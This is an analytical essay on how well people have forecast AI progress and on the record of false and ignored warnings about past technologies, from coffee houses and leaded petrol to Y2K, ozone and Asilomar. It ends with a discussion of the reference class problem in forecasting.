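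AI solved its first Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The forecast in the 2023 survey was that AI would take 27 years to solve a Millennium problem, which was about 24 years too long.

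Few people did better. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, had given a 7 percent chance of this by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with one of the few correct forecasts, made in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's remark is a failed dismissal like Newcomb's, and the same caution applies about how lists of such remarks are compiled.

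Scores on tests of general reasoning also rose too fast for anyone to plan for easily. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. The 30-point difference comes from the software around the model, so "what AI can do" is harder to define, and therefore to forecast, than it sounds.

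Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed.

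### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Short-range forecasts by people who follow AI closely have held up better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions made about a year ahead with the results on five tests of AI's ability at research and related work. On the mathematics test, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On an open-ended machine learning test, the median was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Forecasters were too low on tests of cybersecurity and computer use and too high on a programming test, where they predicted 88 percent and the best system scored 80.9. People who expected AGI soon were about as accurate as people who expected it late, so this short-range record, like others, does not show which group is right about the longer term.

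Even amateur forecasters may have begun underestimating AI progress only recently. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence of a "bias towards faster progress", according to a later review on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Promises about driverless cars clearly show the older kind of error. In 2016 Ford announced a fully autonomous car without a steering wheel for 2021, and the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. But they operate in a limited number of cities, and the company had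 just paused driverless freeway trips across the United States after several cars entered a construction closure.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. Only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90 percent of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Because the website collects the most prominent predictions, its five settled cases may not be representative, a weakness of any list of famous errors. Several of the failed predictions were also early rather than baseless. Todd advises that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen.

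In all these failures, the AI had to do a whole job in the world and keep doing it when something unusual came up, which is much harder than scoring well on a test. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Two Claude models, however, matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

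Economic effects have been slower still. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. So a reader who concludes from 2026 that AI progress will always come sooner than experts say will forecast mathematics well and jobs badly. This matters for AGI because its definition covers virtually every cognitive task, so its date depends on the skills AI acquires last.

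### The forecasts as they stand

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its standing panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel forecast when a system close to AGI would exist, defined as one that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, and the median superforecaster's date was 2047.

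People often cite the 2050 date without its condition, that the event happens this century. After allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the median expert's date for even odds would be around 2057. The question also concerns agreement among panelists, which could come years after the technology if the signs are as disputable as Yudkowsky expects in his fire-alarm essay.

The superforecasters had changed their minds more than anyone else. In the 2022 tournament, they expected slower progress than the experts. By 2026, their date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts', and they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80 percent reliability by 2028, against 2030 for the experts. Both groups' median forecast was that AI would manage such tasks of about three and a half hours at the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three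 hours and six minutes. All the panelists answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the detailed rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, gives a much earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, though METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3.

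Under the group's own model, then less than three months old, a speed-up of the size they inferred had a chance of under 4 percent, even with the settings of the group's most bullish member. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* records that several of them pushed their dates later during 2025, and that two of these brought them forward again in 2026. The METR estimate later that year led them to move their dates further forward. A change of direction within about a year, followed by a result their model had nearly ruled out, is a reason to put a wide range around any date they give. The range should extend towards later years as well as earlier ones, because a forecast that relies on one disputed estimate may move later again if that estimate doesn't hold up.

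## The record of warnings about new technologies

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't settle whether it will be dangerous. The historical evidence on that question is the record of past warnings. Optimists cite a long series of panics over nothing, while their opponents cite doctors and factory inspectors whose warnings were ignored for decades. The one systematic attempt to count false alarms found four, a number that depends heavily on how the researchers defined "false alarm".

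### The optimists' examples

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee, according to the blogger algon33. He made the argument more fully in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that people instinctively fear any change to their world and blame current problems on whatever is new. He mentioned claims that electricity would kill everyone and that train passengers could not breathe above 50 kilometres an hour. He also praised Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings in which people blame jazz or comic books for young people's unwillingness to work.

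The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same case in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm, a16z. He likened the worry about AI to a "moral panic" (Fortune, 2023), wrote that every new technology that matters has set off such a panic, and traced the fear of our own creations back to Prometheus and Frankenstein.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, had worked out the argument in more detail in a 2013 law review article. He defined a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. The causes he listed included nostalgia, the news value of bad news, companies that profit from fear, and people's belief that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. He concluded that people usually adapt, and that education therefore works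 better than rules written before any harm has appeared.

Some popular examples of false alarms are weaker than they look. "People once feared coffee", for instance, combines a mistake about the drink with a complaint about coffee houses that was partly correct. Conversable Economist's *When Coffee Was the Newly Introduced Good Under Attack* (2019) recounts that in 1511 the governor of Mecca saw a group of men drinking coffee in a mosque before a night of prayer and mistook it for wine, which led to the first of many bans. In December 1675 Charles II of England announced that coffee houses had "produced very evil and dangerous effects", as quoted in Human Progress' *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep. 9*, and would have to close in January. He gave way within days. His complaints were about idleness and rumours against his government, and he was right that people plotted in coffee houses.

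Electricity is also a poor example of a false alarm. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on live wires above a Manhattan street in front of a large crowd, and the city had unsafe wires cut down. Electricity turned out fairly safe partly because people who feared it insulated and buried the wires and wrote wiring codes.

LeCun and Andreessen both use arguments besides the historical record. LeCun credits the printing press with the Enlightenment but also with 200 years of religious conflict, and he asks which dangers are real and which are imagined. Andreessen grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and he says the arguments of people who fear AI deserve consideration on their merits. He dismisses the idea that AI will cause human extinction on the grounds that AI is not alive and does not want anything. This is an inside-view argument, so its strength does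 not depend on whether past warnings about technology were false alarms.

LeCun also uses history to show the harm of heeding a false alarm. He says the Ottoman Empire banned printing in Arabic for 200 years and fell behind. In 2017, however, the historian Kathryn Schwartz found little evidence that any sultan had issued such a ban. LeCun was still using the printing press as an analogy in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026).

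### Why panics recur

The psychologist Amy Orben tried to explain the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with a paediatrician, Mary Preston, who in 1941 studied several hundred children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Orben then compares this with recent worries about social media and describes a cycle of four stages:

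1. A new technology becomes popular, and people begin to worry about what it does to the young.
2. Politicians take up the worry but hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. The scientists have no general theory of how such technologies affect people, so they start again from the beginning.
4. Their work is too slow to guide policy. Another technology arrives, and attention moves to that one.

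Optimists can use the first stage, since it describes people worrying whether or not they have good reason. The last stage is a problem for them because, in Orben's account, a panic ends when something newer comes along, even if nobody has found out whether it was justified. Radio dramas may have harmed a few children, or none. Listing the 1941 scare as a false alarm assumes they were harmless, but people abandoned that question without answering it.

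### Warnings that people ignored

Warnings about poisons are easier to check. In October 1924 five men died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a new petrol additive, at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease at Harvard, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. A government committee reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but wanted more research. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research. American cars could legally burn leaded petrol until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

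In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, and the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked it to lung cancer in 1955. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

The decisive studies on tobacco came out in 1950, in Britain and the United States, but many scientists refused to accept them during that decade. According to *Environment and cancer*, the introduction to a journal supplement, they dismissed the evidence as "only statistical" because it did not include randomised trials in people or supporting experiments on animals. That standard was reasonable in a laboratory, but the human trials would have been unethical, so insisting on them would have left the warning "unproven"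 indefinitely.

The largest collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. For the first, the editors asked specialists to date the earliest warnings about a hazard, trace how people responded, and describe the costs. The hazards were technologies "subsequently found to be harmful", as UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning* puts it, so the editors chose their cases by outcome. The agency acknowledges that most of its cases are warnings that nobody acted on. The volumes are therefore good evidence that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, and they describe in detail how this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings come true.

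### Counting false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but found none strong enough to print. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the editors named the year 2000 computer bug and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea as candidates for later study.

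Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) took up the search in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner updated it for the agency's second volume in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. According to that update, the team searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged false alarms. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation.

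They counted a case as a *regulatory false positive* if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk was not there. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and only then for journal articles. Where the reviews disagreed, they usually did not count the case as a false positive. Adding up their list of verdicts gives this result:

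| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that no government acted on | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk that creates another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

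Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but the mechanism was later found not to matter in people. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies whose findings did not hold up. In 1971 the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize in case a fungus badly damaged the crop again, but the fungus returned only in a mild form.

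The fourth case shows that a false alarm can be dangerous. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a strain of flu resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the injection. Officials then stopped the programme because recipients were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, more often than other people. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

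Four out of 88 is less than 5 percent, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, thought their method unintentionally favoured that result. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that they called risks real "even when no real or potential harm has actually been demonstrated". He argues that they sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, and sometimes took an ambiguous statistical link for a cause. He also complains that they counted a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of a real risk, which is presumably why they classed benzene in Perrier water as one.

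Cox has a point, and it is stronger because showing that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A rule that requires such proof will leave nearly every groundless fear in the "jury is still out" row for decades. Hansen and Tickner do admit that other researchers might sort the 88 cases somewhat differently.

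The rule about government action matters even more. The MMR scare is an almost perfect example of a false alarm in the strict sense defined earlier, since large studies found no link between the vaccine and autism and health agencies kept recommending it. Yet it does not count as a false positive, because no government banned the vaccine. Excluding the 13 cases in the trade-off and "too narrow" rows leaves 75. If only MMR and the four official false positives were false alarms, the share would be 7 percent. If every unregulated alarm and every undecided case were false, it would be 63 percent. The study's data can't narrow that range, which is too wide to support either side.

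The 88 cases are also not a fair sample of warnings, because critics of regulation had already called all of them false. The list leaves out warnings that nobody calls false, such as those about asbestos in shipyards, and the many dull fears that everybody has forgotten. The count is better evidence of how reliable the critics were. By Hansen and Tickner's standards, 28 of the alarms the critics had declared false were real. Even if Cox is right about half of those, about one in six of the 88 was real, so any list of silly panics is worth checking before using it.

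The claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers is unsupported, since nobody counted the ignored dangers. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators act only when the evidence is strong. If so, regulation in response to false alarms will be rare even if false alarms are common.

### When people act on a warning

Another difficulty is that a successful warning removes the evidence that it was needed. In the late 1970s, for example, scientists warned that the nitrites used to preserve bacon form cancer-causing compounds. Regulators did not ban nitrites, because they also prevent botulism, but required producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year of a new inspection programme, nearly all American bacon had no detectable amounts of the compounds. Two critics of regulation later listed the warning among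 the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

A few sources of evidence can help show what would have happened if nobody had acted on a warning. Some people may not have acted, and what happened to them can serve as a comparison. Part of the harm may have occurred before the remedy arrived. People also sometimes drop the precaution later, which tests whether it was having any effect.

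The year 2000 bug arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and there was little disruption when the date changed. Italy, Russia and South Korea also had little disruption, although they had started late and spent much less. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money had therefore been wasted. This comparison is the strongest argument that the bug was a false alarm, but it is imperfect because the late starters depended less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired at someone else's expense.

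The Y2K fault was real. In Sheffield, an uncorrected hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. The warning that unrepaired systems would fail was true, but the warning that civilisation would grind to a halt was probably false. Anyone who counts "the Y2K scare" as one item has to choose which warning to score.

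The evidence for the warning about the ozone layer is much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Manufacturers called this speculation. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, so some of the harm had come before most governments acted. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. During the Antarctic spring of that year, research aircraft flying into the hole found that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose, as the theory required.

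Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA later simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Nobody can check that figure directly, but the chemistry in the model had already predicted measurable effects. Ozone depletion is nevertheless one of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner reviewed. They found it in a 1994 book by critics of environmentalism and classed it as a real risk.

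### The Asilomar meeting

The warning about recombinant DNA is harder to classify. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread among people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk. For many experiments these included using a weakened strain that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded.

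When researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory *E. coli*, it proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The guidelines on gene splicing loosened from the late 1970s, and the technique became routine in universities, companies and even schools. Nobody has traced an epidemic to it. For ordinary experiments, then, the alarm looks false even in the strict sense. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter.

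But laboratories never dropped every safeguard. They still use weakened strains and confine work on dangerous microbes to special rooms. The fear also seems more justified when the starting organism is already deadly. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and that the altered virus killed even some mice vaccinated against mousepox. The Asilomar warning seems to have been wrong about most of the experiments, but it may be right about a few.

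The scientists were not necessarily foolish to pause. In 1975 nobody knew how the bacteria would behave, the pause lasted months, and the rules changed as evidence came in. Hansen and Tickner make a similar point about saccharin and swine flu, where officials could not have known that the risk was unreal. A false alarm can still have been worth acting on, which is one reason the number of false alarms can't be treated as the number of mistakes.

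### Two readings of the same history

Two recent essays draw opposite lessons from old warnings. *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), by algon33, argues that the pessimists in the stock examples mostly predicted correctly. Coffee houses did breed revolutions, machines did put textile workers out of work, writing did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, and easier divorce did lead to more divorce. According to algon33, we laugh at these warnings because we have come to like the results, but the people who issued them would look at our lives and feel that they had been right.

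Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* reports that for about three decades before the 1840s, British output and profits rose while wages and living standards stagnated. The Luddites, skilled textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, were right about their own lives, though mostly wrong about the long run. Later prosperity therefore doesn't refute a warning about the next thirty years.

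Still, algon33 judges the warnings leniently. The essay gives no evidence that television destroyed people's ability to read difficult books. American divorce rates did soar, but they have fallen since about 1980, which doesn't fit a story of endless decline. The examples are also hand-picked, since algon33 took them from the optimists. And algon33 concedes that the changes were worth it on balance and that the forecasts of ruin were too pessimistic.

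Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, looks only at warnings that technology would destroy civilisation. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), he dates the first popular warning to the end of the First World War. He says that the early industrial revolution produced none and that the Victorian fear of running out of coal hardly spread beyond intellectuals. If he is right, mass fear of technological doom is about a century old and has not accompanied every invention since Prometheus, which is a problem for Andreessen's argument.

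After the First World War, people feared bombing from the air, and later nuclear blast, worldwide fallout and nuclear winter, then overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Landau-Taylor finds that each fear followed the same course. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some then argue publicly, on looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the idea. The most careful writers avoid giving dates, so nobody can prove them wrong.

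Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and he does not conclude that AI is safe. He asks readers to judge each prophecy on its technical merits and to insist on a complete argument. He has good reason to distrust timetables, and to distrust the popularity of a fear as evidence for it.

His list also has the same fault as the nitrite example, because it includes warnings that people acted on. He says that industry's normal operation solved the pollution problem, but also that most wealthy countries mandated the necessary equipment during the 1970s. He mentions the replacement of CFCs in the same passage. Without the laws, some of these warnings might have come true, at least in part. Much the same may be true of warnings about nuclear war, such as Morgenthau's 1979 forecast.

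The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest, because they grade different claims. Many alarms contained a moderate warning and an extreme one:

| Subject | Moderate warning | Extreme warning |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee houses | People will plot against the king: they did | Society will collapse: it did not |
| Air power | Bombers will destroy cities: they did | European civilisation will end: it did not |
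| Industrial pollution | Smog and ozone loss: both came, then laws reduced them | The Earth will become uninhabitable: it has not |
| Two-digit dates | Unrepaired systems will fail: some did | Modern life will stop: it did not |

Four cases are too few to tell us how common this pattern is, but they show why one reader can honestly conclude that the pessimists were right and another that the predicted catastrophes never happen.

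### From moderate harm to extinction

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction often reply that this history does not apply to their warnings. They argue that a warning that coffee would corrupt London is a different kind of claim, and that its failure is no evidence about machines that might escape human control. Even the extreme warnings in Landau-Taylor's list mostly concerned the end of civilisation, which some people would have survived.

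Counting failed prophecies of extinction tells us very little about how likely extinction was, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. This undermines the common inference that the risk was low, but what estimate past inventions can support is a more complicated question.

The record still has some bearing on AI. If people tend to exaggerate, they may well exaggerate about AI too, and the habits that Thierer and Landau-Taylor describe don't depend on the size of the danger. But an exaggerated danger can still be serious. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. European civilisation survived, but by Landau-Taylor's estimate the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people. Someone who had heavily discounted Baldwin's forecast would still have had good reason to build air-raid shelters.

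When extreme warnings did not come true, it was often because people noticed the first damage and did something about it, as they did with live wires, ozone and smog. LeCun expects the same for AI. He compares it to the jet engine, which became extraordinarily reliable through decades of refinement without a separate science of jet engine safety, and he expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures keeping pace. Engineers could learn from failed engines because a failure killed at most the people nearby. Those who fear extinction say that the first serious loss of control over a superhuman AI might leave nobody able to correct it. The history of corrected harms is a fair guide to AI if LeCun is right about gradual progress, but not if his opponents are right, because those earlier dangers allowed a second attempt and AI would not. A list of old panics cannot settle which of them is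 right, because they disagree about how AI will fail.

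## Why one event fits many reference classes, and rules for choosing

Yann LeCun groups AI with the jet engine, and people who fear extinction reply that AI belongs with dangers that allow no second attempt. Forecasters face this kind of dispute whenever they predict from past cases. The *reference class problem* is that any single case belongs to many classes, the outcome is more common in some than in others, and the counts alone do not determine which class to use.

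Insurers face the problem every day. Suppose Anna is 22, lives in a rural county and drives an old hatchback, and an insurer wants to know how likely she is to crash this year. With made-up figures, the records might look like this:

| Class that Anna belongs to | Drivers | Crashed last year | Crash rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the country | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% | 4.96–5.04% |
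| Drivers under 25 | 100,000 | 12,000 | 12% | 11.8–12.2% |
| Drivers under 25 in her county | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 7.4–10.9% |
| Drivers under 25 in her county with her model of car | 50 | 3 | 6% | 2.1–16.2% |

Anna belongs in every row. An insurer who wants a high premium can cite 12 percent, and Anna can cite 5.

Lawyers also disagree about which reference class to use. The legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill at least doubled her risk. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. Suppose her risk after the spill was 3 in 1,000. If the background risk for the women her lawyer chose is 1 in 1,000, the spill tripled her risk. If the background risk for smokers is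 2 in 1,000, the spill raised it by only half. Both comparisons are reasonable, but she wins only under the first.

### Reichenbach's rule

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed in 1949 that forecasters use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Anna's case shows why a narrower class should override a broader one. The 12 percent figure averages young drivers across every county. Once the insurer knows that young drivers in Anna's county crash at a rate of 9 percent, using 12 percent for her means including people known to differ from her in a way that matters. The insurer has no similar reason to prefer the national figure, because it contains no information about Anna that the county figure lacks.

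Taken to the limit, the rule is useless. The narrowest class that contains Anna is Anna herself, and her crash rate for this year will be either 0 or 100 percent. The word "reliable" is there to stop the narrowing before that point, and statisticians can calculate roughly where. If a share *p* of *n* cases had the outcome, the typical gap between that share and the underlying rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

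If the true rate is 9 percent, the typical gap between the observed rate and the true one is about 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 drivers and about 4 points for 50. Halving the gap takes four times as many cases. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (James Franklin, 2010) gives the example of a surveillance video on which 18 of 20 cars ran a red light. The obvious estimate of the chance that a car the camera missed also ran the light is 90 percent, but with only 20 cars, any rate from about 70 to 97 percent is plausible. With 180 out of 200, the range would shrink to about 85 to 93 percent.

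The philosopher Henry Kyburg turned this into a test, which Paul Thorn describes in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*. A narrower class overrides a broader one unless its range contains the broader one's whole range, in which case it is only less precise. The range for Anna's county, 7.4 to 10.9 percent, does not contain the national range for young drivers, so the county figure overrides the national one. The range for her model of car, 2.1 to 16.2 percent, contains the county's whole range, so the insurer should use the county figure of 9 percent. Thorn shows that Kyburg's test sometimes keeps a broad figure that should be overridden, but it handles simple cases like this one well.

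Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Thorn imagines that 60 percent of small dogs and 40 percent of boarhounds live to twelve. A neighbour's dachshund, Flint, belongs to both classes, and nobody has figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases, but Thorn thinks it reasonable to put Flint's chances of living to twelve between 40 and 60 percent.

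The right figure can fall outside that range, however. Suppose 5 percent of all drivers crash in a year, compared with 12 percent of young drivers and 10 percent of people who drive mostly at night. Young people who drive mostly at night might well crash at a rate of 20 percent, because each feature adds to the risk. The same could be true when two reference classes give different figures for AI.

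Thorn also discusses rigged classes. The class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve contains Flint and is narrower than "dogs". Almost none of its members reached twelve, but only because the definition excludes the dachshunds that did. Using "failed doomsday predictions" as a class for AI has the same fault, since every prediction in it is false by definition. A usable class would include all doomsday predictions.

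### Why degrees of belief do not escape the problem

For a long time the problem looked like a defect in one theory of probability, the *frequency* theory, on which a probability simply is the share of cases in a class. Someone who says "my 10 percent is only a degree of belief" might therefore hope to avoid it. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007, in a paper called *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that the other main theories run into it as well:

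- On the *classical* theory, a probability is the number of favourable possibilities divided by the number of equal possibilities. The answer depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities.
- On the *propensity* theory, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Anna driving and Anna driving on ice are different set-ups, and both may describe the same journey.
- On the *logical* theory, it is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. "Anna is under 25" and "Anna lives in a rural county" support the conclusion that she will crash to different degrees.
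- On the *subjective* theory, which many Bayesians hold, it is a person's degree of belief.

Some supporters of the subjective theory require only that beliefs be consistent, so that the chances of a crash and of no crash add up to 100 percent. They avoid the reference class problem, but only because they let Anna give a crash any probability. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, since they leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. Other Bayesians require beliefs to match known frequencies where there are any, so they still face the problem of choosing which frequencies to use.

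Hájek treats every probability as relative to some condition. There is a chance of a crash given that Anna is under 25 and another given that she lives in her county, and the two don't conflict. Franklin defends a similar view in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*. If all we know about Tex is that he is a Texan and that 90 percent of Texans are rich, the chance that he is rich is 90 percent. If we also learn that he is a philosopher, we are asking for a probability based on different evidence. This clarifies what the probabilities mean, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle which one to act on. A person deciding what to do needs one number, given everything they know, and usually nobody has counted cases that match all of it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that reading a probability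 as a degree of belief does not help until we know which objective facts ought to constrain the belief.

### Letting the data choose

Cheng proposes that courts treat the choice of class like the choice of how complicated a model should be, a problem statisticians have already worked on. A wiggly curve drawn through every point in a scatter of data fits those points perfectly but predicts new ones badly, because it follows the noise. Cheng argues that a class that is too narrow goes wrong in the same way, and that one that is too broad is like a straight line drawn through data that bend.

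Statisticians have formulas for striking the balance. One that Cheng recommends, according to Franklin, is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of rates the model has to estimate, and *L* is the probability the model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. Dividing one class into two adds one rate, so it lowers the score only if ln *L* rises by more than 1. In the made-up records above, separating young drivers in Anna's county from those elsewhere raises ln *L* by about 4.7. Separating the county's young drivers who have her model of car from the rest raises it by only about 0.3. The formula therefore selects the 9 percent figure, as Kyburg's test did.

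The formula ranks the classes that people put forward, which is enough in a courtroom, where there are usually two. Cheng does not think it finds the one correct class.

Franklin prefers a simpler rule. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome in the data, and the ideal class consists of the cases that share every relevant feature with the case at hand. He discusses Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips. The court used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but nobody believes that toll collecting correlates with the weight of heroin a smuggler carries. If the ideal class is too small, the forecaster has to combine broader classes that may conflict, and Franklin calls that problem unsolved.

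Both methods need data in which the outcome sometimes happened and sometimes did not. The usual measure of whether a feature *x* goes along with an outcome *y* is the correlation coefficient:

r = cov(x, y) / (σₓ σᵧ)

The top line measures how far the two vary together, and σ measures how much each varies by itself. Let *y* be "a new technology wiped out humanity". *y* is zero in every row of the data, so it does not vary, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. However we divide past technologies, each part has an extinction rate of zero and the data fit perfectly, so Cheng's formula always favours leaving them undivided. We therefore cannot tell from these data whether autonomy, cheapness or intelligence makes a technology more likely to kill everyone.

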